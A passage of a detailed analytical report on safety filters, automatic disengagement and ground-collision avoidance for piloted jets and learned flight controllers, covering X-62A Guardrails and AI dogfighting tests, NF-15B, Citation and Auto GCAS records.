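At the floor, Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest improving the backup manoeuvre or retuning $\lambda$. But if retuning delays the intervention, the filter has less room to take over smoothly, so complaints about early intervention could give way to complaints about abruptness.

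### Flying at the geofence

In the geofence test, the pilot began by flying straight at the fence. Guardrails converted the distance to the fence into a time to collision. An aircraft 2 kilometres away and closing at 200 metres per second has 10 seconds left. If it turns so that it closes at 100 metres per second, it has 20 seconds, and if it turns parallel to the fence, the aircraft never reaches it.

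The filter now had to coordinate both commands, banking the aircraft while adding enough load factor to hold altitude. At about 25 seconds, its commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and it turned the aircraft parallel to the fence. From about 35 to 60 seconds, the pilot made aggressive roll inputs towards the fence. With $\lambda$ close to 1, the filter greatly reduced these inputs, and the aircraft stayed parallel to the boundary.

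If $\lambda$ were 0.95, a pilot's request to roll towards the fence at 60 degrees per second would contribute only 3 degrees per second to the blend. The backup controller could cancel that by commanding about 3 degrees per second in the opposite direction.

The fence test is better evidence for the blended design than the load factor test, because the filter had to predict a turn and use two controls at once. The pilot kept partial control at the altitude limits but had almost none for about 25 seconds at the fence. That was appropriate in this test because every request was unsafe, but the filter would also have suppressed most of any request to dodge another aircraft during that time.

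### Combining the limits

A turn and a pull-up both use the wing's lift, so enforcing a geofence and an altitude floor together is harder for a filter than enforcing either alone. In the earlier example of a 5-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 8 metres of altitude in a 3 g pull-up with the wings level but about 31 metres at 60 degrees of bank, ignoring the delay before the load factor builds.

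In the first combined test, the pilot climbed to just under 22,000 feet, then flew towards the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down, to reach both limits at about the same time. Guardrails started to intervene at about 100 seconds. It banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g. The aircraft violated neither limit.

The test ended at about 140 seconds, when the pilot took over from the filter. Singletary and colleagues don't give a reason, and it may have been the planned end of the run. Because of the takeover, the run shows the filter entering a recovery from both limits but not handing control back afterwards.

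The team then added the 4 g limit. In one run, the pilot descended from 22,000 feet towards the fence and the floor:

| Time | What the pilot did | What Guardrails did |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 s | Flew towards the fence while descending | Took over gradually and banked the jet to 75 degrees |
| 120 to 150 s | Tried to bank towards the fence | Prevented it |
| About 150 s | Turned away from the fence | Returned control |
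| 150 to 180 s | Banked 75 degrees the other way, turned hard at the fence and lowered the nose | Allowed the manoeuvre at first |
| From about 180 s | Pressed towards the fence, then pulled up hard at the floor | Kept the jet out of the forbidden airspace and held the load factor command to 4 g |

The limits in this run were only just compatible. A level turn needs 3.9 g at 75 degrees of bank and would exceed the 4 g limit at more than 75.5 degrees. Beyond that angle, the filter would have had to let the jet descend or exceed the load factor limit, or roll it to a shallower bank and turn more slowly.

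At the floor, the pilot was pulling up, which was the same direction as the filter's correction. That part of the run therefore tests whether Guardrails allows a helpful command while limiting its strength, but not whether it enforces the floor when a pilot keeps pushing down.

The final run lasted ten minutes, and the pilot tried several times to violate the limits. Guardrails took control whenever necessary and then returned it to the pilot. It kept the aircraft above the floor and on the correct side of the fence, even when that meant rolling in the opposite direction to the one the pilot requested. During hard pulls, the load factor command stayed within limits, but the measured load factor again slightly exceeded them.

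This run is the most convincing of the set because the filter stopped several attacks, each starting from wherever the last recovery left the aircraft. One success could be due to an easy approach angle, but several are harder to explain that way. The repeated handovers also tested whether the filter releases control properly, which a single recovery does not.

### What the 100% figure leaves out

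Singletary and colleagues report that the measured load factor exceeded its limit in several runs, but they count all 14 test points as successes. The success rate would be lower if any measured value over a limit counted as a failure. In the runs they describe, the aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits.

The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues mention this only as a reason to add limits on angle of attack and pitch in future, but it may be the most serious problem. At a given speed, the drag caused by lift grows with the square of the load factor. In a level turn at 3.9 g, this drag is about 15 times what it is in straight flight, so the aircraft slows quickly unless the engine can make up the difference.

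Guardrails can't predict that loss because its model has no equation for airspeed. Slowing down tightens a turn at a fixed bank, which helps the jet avoid the fence, but it also reduces the load factor the wing can produce. A jet that could pull at most 6 g at 200 metres per second could pull only about 3.4 g at 150, too little for a backup turn at 75 degrees of bank. No reported run went that far, and the pilot or the safety trips could have intervened, but the proof does not rule out such a slowdown.

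The published results also contain no handling ratings, such as Cooper-Harper scores with the filter on and off, although pilots' comments helped to tune the backup turn. Singletary and colleagues call the bouncing "mild", but a pilot trying to hold a precise altitude near the floor might disagree. The only detailed public account of the flights appears to be the developers' own, so a Test Pilot School evaluation would be valuable.

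### What 14 successes can establish

Suppose that the filter has the same probability $p$ of failing in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1 - p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

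For 14 trials, $p_{\max}$ is 19.3%, so the results are compatible with a filter that fails in nearly one trial in five. A filter that failed in one trial in ten would have a 23% chance of passing all 14, and one that failed in one trial in twenty would have a 49% chance.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 19.3% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
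| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials. It gives 21% for 14 trials, which is slightly too high, but it is accurate when there are many trials. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 214 campaigns of this size without a failure, which would take more than eight years at two weeks each.

These figures are optimistic because the 14 test points were not independent. All used the same aircraft, the same simplified model and a similar set of limits. If the filter failed only in strong wind, a hundred more flights in calm air would not reveal the problem. Each flight with a different wind, fuel load, speed or entry angle would provide more information than a repeat of the same run.

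The 19% bound is harsh as a measure of normal flying, because the pilot was deliberately trying to exceed the limits. If a pilot reached a limit once in 1,000 flight hours, a failure rate of 19% per encounter would mean about one failure in 5,200 hours. The ten-minute run also contained several encounters. Counting them separately would increase the number of trials, although encounters within one flight have even more in common than separate test points.

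The smallest margin in each encounter would be more informative than the count of passes, because fourteen passes could occur with either large or small margins. If the aircraft cleared the floor by an average of 60 metres, and the clearances typically varied by 10 metres, it would cross the floor only in conditions quite unlike the tests. If the average were 15 metres with the same variation, a violation would be likely before long.

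### The developers' commercial interest

Andrew Singletary, the lead author, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws Robotics. Its product, Supervisor, intercepts commands from a robot's control software and checks whether they are safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *3Laws nabs $4.1M in seed funding to make autonomous robots safer* (2024). The company announced the $4.1 million on 3 October 2024, less than two weeks after the last test. 3Laws lists Aaron Ames, another of the paper's four authors, as a founder. The paper's biographical notes disclose Singletary's position, but the entry on Ames does not mention the company.

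An Air Force test and evaluation programme funded the research itself. The commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the headline figure of 100% success, since the people who gain from that figure also decided how to describe the results. It is no reason to doubt the recorded altitudes and load factors, and the paper does report unfavourable results, including the overshoots, the bouncing and the lost speed.

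### From a pilot to a learned controller

If the model is right, the blended-filter proof covers a network's requests as well as a pilot's, and the flights give some reason to trust the model. But they don't show how the filter would perform with a network. The pilot pushed hard and sometimes for a long time, but a person can reverse the stick only a few times per second, while a network could alternate between hard left and hard right at every update. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half of each reversal would still reach the aircraft, and delays that the simplified model leaves out might then matter much more. A network might also hold the aircraft at a limit for an hour.

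The pilot also contributed by pulling up at the floor at least once and taking over from the filter in another run. The pilot knew that the aircraft had a filter and what it was for. If the filter weakened its command, a learned controller trained without the filter might command more and keep working against the recovery.

A direct test would have a neural network fly the same runs, including the ten-minute one, and compare its smallest margins and number of handovers with the pilot's. The HAVE HOLIDAYS programme, which tried out enhanced safety rules on the X-62A in April 2026, came closer to this because it also put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't identify the software behind the rules, or say whether the agent was a learned one or whether the rules ever overrode it.

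## Learned controllers flown on piloted jets behind automatic disengagement

Learned controllers flew on the X-62A before Guardrails did, but with simpler protection. The jet monitors over 200 limits. When it approaches one, a safety trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. According to The Air Current, engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s. They left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet in 2022 to run machine learning software.

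### What happens in a safety trip

According to Calspan (2022), which supports the X-62A's flight tests, the experimental software runs alongside the jet's original flight control computer. A conventional controller is therefore always ready to take over. The aircraft can disengage the experiment automatically if it detects an unsafe command, and the safety pilot can disengage it at any time.

A safety trip works much like a latched switching filter, but its backup controller only steadies the aircraft until a person takes over. Test pilot Bill Gray, who was a safety pilot for the flights with learned controllers, calls a trip "disconcerting". One reason is that an aircraft can't stop rotating immediately. Suppose a jet is rolling at 180 degrees per second when the trip occurs, and its roll rate then decays with a time constant of half a second. The jet will roll another 90 degrees, so the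 pilot will see the bank angle keep changing even though the recovery is working.

The trips and the safety pilot let the school rate every test as low risk while flying what Gray calls "completely unproven robots". There was no other way to approve the network. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports Colonel Valpiani's warning that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

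### From simulated opponents to a real F-16

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the agents came from two programmes. Agents from the laboratory's own programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew dogfights against simulated opponents. All of them had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. Engineers could switch between the two sets of agents in minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the manager of Air Combat Evolution, said in DARPA (2023) that the team had no major problems.

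The agents had learned some of their safety rules in training. They consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, but nothing in those simulations stopped them from overloading the aircraft, so the wins are poor evidence of how they would fight in a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. According to a Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team also trained and tested the agents to respect the flight envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules.

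The companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI supplied agents, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied another as a benchmark. Aerospace America reports that the team often changed software overnight and uploaded it while the jet was taxiing or already in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Nobody could have recertified a conventional flight controller at that pace, but the safety trips did not depend on the code being changed.

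In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, almost certainly their combined closing speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which is implausible in a dogfight. The magazine also reports 21 flights before the dogfights, whereas the Defense Department's count of 21 includes flights in September 2023. Officials have not released the agents' win-loss record.

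Two jets 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would meet in 1.1 seconds if they flew straight at each other. At that range, a safety trip followed by a pilot's takeover would probably be too slow to prevent a collision. The crews' protection in those passes must have come mostly from earlier precautions: the gradual build-up, the agents' training, the pilots' judgement and rules for breaking off. At Shield AI's minimum separation of 1,000 feet, the same closing speed leaves less than 0.6 seconds.

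### Pilot takeovers and automatic trips

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to them. These are good results, but they cover only the pilots' actions. Safety trips happen automatically, so an agent could have caused several without anyone touching the switch.

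None of these accounts gives the number of automatic trips. Aerospace America comes closest to ruling them out, reporting that the two pilots on board "never had to take over control from the AI". Because every trip ends with a pilot flying, this could mean that there were no trips, but it could also mean only that no pilot decided to intervene. A DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense says that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight, but an agent could follow those norms and still cause a trip, because the monitored limits lie well inside what the aircraft can safely do.

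The number of automatic trips would show how often the learned controllers reached a limit, which the absence of pilot takeovers cannot show. Even with zero trips in 21 flights, the true rate could be as high as one flight in every seven or eight, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the same controller on every flight, but the team flew several agents and kept rewriting them, so the evidence about any single version is even weaker.

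The same ambiguity applies to a later demonstration. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat on 2 May 2024, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. FlightGlobal dates the flight to 3 May and quotes the Air Force as saying that the flight controls "remained untouched". That doesn't rule out an automatic disengagement, which can happen without anyone touching the controls.

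### Lockheed Martin's adaptive controller

Lockheed Martin has also used the X-62A to test software that changes how the jet responds to commands, whereas the dogfighting agents decided where it should go. The company's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes the Smart Adaptive Flight Control Environment (SAFE), which adjusts the flight control laws in real time. Engineers usually make such corrections on the ground between flights. The company says SAFE could be added to any aircraft's existing control laws.

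How much SAFE learned during these flights is unclear. Lockheed Martin says the system links to machine learning methods so that it can "learn on the fly", but the company also describes online learning to correct control errors as part of the next version. The announcement doesn't report how many flights took place, how large a correction SAFE could make or whether SAFE caused any safety trips.

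If adaptive software such as SAFE changed the aircraft's response in flight, a safety filter's model of the aircraft could become wrong even though nothing had broken. A trip system that only compares measurements with fixed limits doesn't have this problem.

### The X-62A's tests in 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the X-62A to evade simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. This required manoeuvres at the limits of the jet's flight envelope, where safety trips are more likely than in gentler flying. Test Pilot School students flew over 100 test points after billions of simulated missions, according to a company statement quoted by The Aviationist. Test pilots could disengage the agent.

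The students also gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which assess how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. If an agent that turned smoothly in simulation began to reverse its roll commands rapidly in flight, a monitor could flag the difference long before the jet reached a limit. The announcement describes the algorithms as a way to characterise agents and doesn't mention any ability to override one. It also doesn't give the number of test points that ended in a trip.

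Two more programmes flew in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to runtime assurance because it had an outside agent and rules for enforcing user-set limits. Kohler reports that engineers finished ground testing for both programmes within three months.

Most limits that a trip system monitors, such as an angle of attack limit, follow from the aircraft's design, but a user might set a different geofence or altitude floor for each mission. Guardrails enforced user-set limits of this kind with a human pilot. Kohler lists the agent and the safety rules as separate parts of HAVE HOLIDAYS but doesn't say whether the rules supervised the agent. The rules may have been a filter, checks on the agent's plans, or only a trigger for disengagement.

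### Agents on a standard F-16 and a Gripen

The US Air Force and DARPA have modified several standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM so that they can test AI agents on more than one jet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the first modified jet flew two years after the modifications began. The next tests will involve multiple agents for combat beyond visual range, and the jets will later fly together.

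The VENOM kit has a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. The kit also leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the jet's normal limits on load factor and angle of attack presumably still apply. DARPA says this arrangement ensures a safe environment for testing, but doesn't mention automatic disengagement. A switch protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices the problem and acts in time, so the X-62A's low-risk rating doesn't necessarily apply to the VENOM jets, even if they fly the same agents.

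In Sweden, the defence company Helsing and the aircraft maker Saab gave an AI agent called Centaur control of a Gripen E fighter in 2025. Centaur learned by fighting copies of itself in simulation. Helsing (2025) reports flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot available. Breaking Defense reports three flights in all, the last against a real Gripen D. The engagements were beyond visual range, so the pilot would normally have had much more time to react than in the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes.

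### A limited neural network on NASA's F-15

Much earlier, in 2006, NASA flew a neural network on a piloted fighter, a modified F-15 called the NF-15B. The network adjusted the control laws as it learned how the aircraft was responding, with the aim of helping a pilot keep control after damage or a failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a set of flights in which engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable in pitch to test whether the network could adapt.

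The network could only add a bounded correction to conventional control laws. It ran on its own processor, with software written to a lower assurance level than the control laws, which ran on a system with four redundant channels. Bosworth explains that a floating limiter checked the network's signals before they affected the aircraft.

In general, a floating limiter keeps a signal inside a band around its recent value and moves the band slowly as the signal changes. For example, the band might extend 2 units above and below its centre and move by at most 1 unit per second. If the network's correction suddenly jumps by 10 units, the limiter allows an increase of 2 units at first and then 1 more each second, which gives the pilot or a monitor several seconds to react. Unlike the XQ-58A's limiters, a floating limiter can restrict how fast an otherwise acceptable command changes, but it still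 lets a slow drift through.

The NF-15B is therefore an early case of separate software changing a neural network's output in flight. The limiter checked the size and speed of a correction but not whether the aircraft could still recover from a dive. The conventional control laws also provided most of the control, so the flights tested a learned controller much less than the X-62A's dogfights did.

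### Learning from scratch on a Cessna Citation

Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center went further in one respect by flying a controller that began each test with no information about the aircraft, a Cessna Citation II small business jet. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes flights in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller had to follow automatically generated pitch-rate or roll-rate commands, one axis at a time.

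It first moved the control surfaces in a set pattern for about 20 seconds and fitted a simple model to the response:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta \delta_t$$

Here $\Delta x_t$ is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and $\Delta\delta_t$ is the change in the control surfaces. $F$ describes how the motion continues by itself, and $G$ how strongly the control surfaces affect it. The controller then estimated the long-term penalty for its tracking errors and control movements, and chose the control changes that would minimise it. It estimated the penalty with a quadratic function instead of a neural network, because a network would have needed more data and computing power.

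In two of the November trials, the estimate of $G$ had the wrong sign, so the controller moved the elevator the wrong way and put the aircraft into an abnormal flight condition. A simplified controller that tries to remove its whole error $e$ in one step shows why the sign matters so much. If $\hat{G}$ is its estimate of the true value $G$, the error after the next step is

$$e_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{G}{\hat{G}}\right)e_k.$$

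An estimate that is 20% too small shrinks the error to a quarter and reverses its sign. An estimate half the true size but with the wrong sign triples the error at every step. An error of 1 degree per second would grow to 27 degrees per second after three steps if nothing limited the elevator.

The controller succeeded in 16 of the 21 trials. In the sequential method, it finished learning before the test and its settings then stayed fixed, while in the continuous method it kept learning throughout.

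| Learning method | Pitch trials that succeeded | Roll trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Continuous | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

Continuous learning seems clearly better, particularly in roll, where the aircraft tends to drift away from level flight while the controller is still learning. But the team flew all the continuous trials after the sequential ones, and by then had already learned from its earlier failures. Some successes were also rough. With the flaps fully extended, for example, the roll response oscillated slightly.

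The protection against a bad command was mostly mechanical. The test computer drove the control surfaces through the autopilot's motors, which had friction clutches that the pilot could overpower by pushing on the ordinary controls. The pilot could also disconnect the system with a switch. In 't Veld, Mulder and Looye (2018) explain in *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II* that this arrangement allowed the aircraft's designers to certify the system without any control software. The designers assumed that the software might suddenly command full deflection in roll, pitch and yaw at once. Simulations showed that the pilot would have time to notice and recover, and flight tests confirmed this throughout the range of speeds and altitudes.

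This approach doesn't require predicting what a learned controller will do, but a sudden full deflection may not be the worst possible command. Repeatedly reversing the rudder could stress the structure more than holding it to one side, so a complete worst-case analysis would need to include oscillations.

Engineers on board could also disengage the controller from a laptop. A software watchdog compared the motion predicted by the controller's model with the measured motion, so the engineers could see when the model was getting worse. People had to decide whether to intervene, unlike on the X-62A, where disengagement is automatic. The Citation trials began at least 2,000 metres above sea level and at about 100 metres per second, which gave the crew more time to react than in a low-flying fighter.

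Before the flights, the team used a search algorithm to find the combination of modelling errors that made the controller perform worst, then retuned the controller for that case. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 design requirements, of which the team checked 11. A controller meant to rescue damaged aircraft would also need to meet the other four: resistance to turbulence, response quality, tolerance of engine failures and handling qualities.

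Delft's work on neural networks trained before flight was at an earlier stage. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) added realistic sensor noise, delays and actuator behaviour to simulations of such a network to prepare for a future flight campaign.

### What disengagement costs

Disengagement ends the test point. If an agent reaches a limit at random, once every ten minutes on average, it has a 74% chance of finishing a three-minute dogfight without being disengaged. If it reaches a limit every two minutes on average, the chance falls to 22%. A filter that corrected the command and then returned control to the agent could let the interrupted dogfights continue.

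Trips can also bias the results, because the dogfights that finish will tend to be those in which the agent flew less aggressively or met an easier opponent. Counting only completed dogfights would therefore make the agent look better than it is, so evaluators need to report the interrupted ones as well.

In other ways, disengagement gives clearer evidence than filtering. Until the trip, the aircraft follows the learned controller's commands exactly, so the recorded data describe that controller alone, rather than a mixture of it and the backup controller as under a blended filter. Each trip also marks when the network exceeded a limit, whereas a filter can hide poor commands by correcting them smoothly. And because a trip is latched, the protective system doesn't keep counteracting the network's commands.

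The larger drawback is the need for a pilot. At 200 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, a jet loses about 68 metres of altitude each second. If a trip stops the jet's rotation but leaves the pilot to pull out of the dive, and the pilot takes three seconds to respond, the jet loses about 205 metres before the pull-up begins. The limits must allow for that loss, which leaves less of the flight envelope for the experiment. A filter can start the pull-up itself. On a drone, the person taking over is on the ground and may also face a delayed or broken radio link.

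The two methods work well together. Have Leash planned to use an optimising filter with a separate envelope monitor behind it, and the X-62A's trips remained available during the Guardrails flights. For a learned controller, the filter could handle frequent, predictable conflicts with a geofence or altitude floor, so the trips would be needed only for rarer failures, including failures of the filter. Comparing the number of trips with the filter on and off would be a simple way to measure how much the filter helped.

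### Has a learned controller flown behind an advanced filter?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published account of a full-scale aircraft flying with a learned controller under an optimising or blended filter. The X-62A flew learned agents in 2022 and 2023 and a blended filter in 2024. Singletary and colleagues tested that filter only with a human pilot, though they note that an AI pilot can fly the jet. Molnar and colleagues paired a neural network with an optimising filter on a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

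Other flights have paired learned software with simpler or smaller-scale protection. The Caravan's monitor chose between a network's route and a backup route. The NF-15B and XQ-58A limited the size of a network's signals. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested networks with an optimising filter on quadrotors, but these flew indoors as stand-ins for spacecraft.

It is unclear whether two of the X-62A programmes used a runtime assurance filter on a learned controller. Breaking Defense reports that the dogfighting team worked to "encode safety algorithms for the AI pilot", which could equally mean a filter or rules built into the agents or their training. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more likely to have used a filter, because its safety rules enforced limits from outside the aircraft's normal envelope protection and an autonomous agent was on board. To settle the question, the Test Pilot School would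 have to disclose whether that agent was a learned controller, whether the rules supervised it, and how they changed its commands.

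## Automatic ground collision avoidance in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014, so its record comes from ordinary service rather than planned tests. It is a switching filter whose primary controller is a human pilot. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out, becoming disoriented or fixating on a target. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

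### From prediction to pull-up

Auto GCAS has an implicit monitor, so it repeatedly simulates its own recovery and acts when that recovery is about to stop working. Skoog divides the cycle into functions, which run roughly in this order:

1. Sensors supply the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, with an allowance for error.
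3. It scans the stored terrain map around that path and reduces the terrain to a simpler profile.
4. It compares the path with the profile and calculates how much time is left before a recovery would pass too close to the ground.
5. When no time is left, it checks that its data are sound, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. It alerts the pilot, records the event and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

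The pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything for it to work.

The terrain map makes a large difference to the timing, because a filter that assumed the ground was flat would act far too late when the ground ahead rises. A jet at 200 metres per second in a 20-degree dive over flat ground would lose about 130 metres in a 5 g pull-up that takes effect after one second, or about 200 metres if it also needs a second to roll out of a bank. If its wings are level but the ground ahead rises at 10 degrees, the jet has to climb as steeply as the slope, so it must start the recovery about 240 metres above the ground.

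Navigation errors matter for the same reason. On that slope, a horizontal position error of 100 metres makes the predicted ground height wrong by about 18 metres. Engineers can allow for such errors by making the system act earlier, but that can impede the pilot, and the developers ranked avoiding this above preventing collisions.

### From research to ordinary service

Development of the system had begun by 1983, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the research ended in 2011, after the F-16 flight tests described earlier. The system reached the F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015 and the F-35 in late 2019. In June 2019, according to Castrejon, a test pilot flew an F-35C low through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false warnings.

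Lockheed Martin says more than 600 Block 40 and 50 F-16s had the system by about 2019, and it expects the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. Older F-16s are harder to equip. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that Taiwan's jets need modifications because they have analogue flight controls.

Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026, before it had begun installing Auto GCAS. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to update software from July and hardware from September, and to equip every jet before the end of 2028. The 2028 deadline is a year later than the one TVBS reported soon after the crash. The US Navy is also about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

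### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

The first F-16 that Auto GCAS saved was flying over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four confirmed saves. Castrejon reports that by June 2023 the official count had reached 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved.

The public count of aircraft saved has not changed since June 2023. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave the same figures when announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with the system, but called them a minimum. Twelve aircraft in under nine years is about 1.4 a year. At that rate, the chance of no further save between June 2023 and December 2026 would be less than 1%, so the count is probably out of date.

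Pilots contributed to some of the saves. Popular Science describes two over the Nevada Test and Training Range in which pilots had blacked out under high g. Auto GCAS acted at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. Lockheed Martin says that the student pilot saved over Arizona in 2016 also woke up and added to the pull. The Air Force credits the system with saving the two pilots in Nevada, which seems fair, since neither could have started the recovery. But these cases don't show how each recovery would have ended if the pilot had stayed unconscious.

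The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The 12 saves can't confirm that figure, because an encounter is counted only if the aircraft survives. Even if they were 12 successes in 12 fair trials, a failure rate of up to 22% would remain plausible at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 2% at that confidence would take 149 successes in a row.

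### Accidents it did not prevent

On 1 December 2014, a few months after the first F-16s received Auto GCAS, an F-16 equipped with the system crashed at night during a combat mission in the Middle East. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the flight had turned back because of a fault in the wingman's landing gear door. While preparing to land, the pilot unknowingly descended from 3,000 feet above sea level to the ground, at 1,680 feet, in 32 seconds. The pilot pulled up hard in the last second but died on impact.

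Auto GCAS was working normally but did not act because the landing gear handle was down, which disables both the system and the spoken altitude warning. The only remaining cue was a flashing altitude figure in the corner of the head-up display.

This rule makes sense because every landing is a deliberate descent to the ground, which an active system would try to interrupt. But the handle is a crude indicator of the pilot's intent. This jet hit the ground 9.5 nautical miles short of the runway, where no pilot would intend to land. The system would have stayed active under a rule that switched it off only near a runway and close to a normal approach path. That rule would have required a reliable list of runways, including those at wartime bases.

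The jet was sinking at about 41 feet per second on average, so pulling up a second or two earlier would probably have prevented the crash. The crash is therefore weak evidence against the prediction method, but it strongly suggests that the rules for disabling a filter need as much scrutiny as the filter.

Auto GCAS can also fail when the aircraft loses electrical power, as it did before a 2023 F-16 crash in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jet partly lost power 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot where the horizon is. The fault therefore made the pilot more likely to become disoriented and disabled the system that could have prevented a resulting collision with the ground. Investigators could not determine what caused the power loss.

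These two accidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published a full list of ground collisions by aircraft with Auto GCAS. Such a list would need to show whether the system was switched off, had failed, or acted too late in each crash. It would exclude the Taiwanese crash, because that jet didn't have the system.

### Nuisance activations and pilots' trust

The rate of nuisance activations in service, in which the system interrupts a pilot who is in no danger, does not appear to be public. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the 416th Flight Test Squadron still tests fixes for problems found in the field, but that doesn't establish the rate.

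Even a low rate of nuisance activations could affect pilots' everyday experience more than saves do. If 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year and Auto GCAS saves 1.4 of them a year, there is one save for about every 86,000 flight hours. At one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, the goal that LeClair and colleagues propose for light aircraft in cruise, pilots would experience about 86 nuisance activations for each save. A typical pilot would have one nuisance activation every five years and would never experience a save.

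Before the system entered service, it met what ASASI's slides call "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite its potential to save lives. According to the slides, pilots' trust grew later because of extensive pilot interviews and surveys, efforts to make the system's workings visible, and repeated redesign.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed test pilots and found that their trust in the system depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Koltai, Ho and colleagues also interviewed test pilots for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, and Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) interviewed the system's engineers for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Test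 pilots know a system's limits unusually well and can ask for changes, so their trust may not predict that of a squadron pilot who receives the finished product.

In the first year of the study reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) held semi-structured interviews with Air Force pilots flying the F-16 in service. Pilots generally accepted and trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, strengthened their trust. They tended to blame faults on hardware. They also reported that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off or hide an activation.

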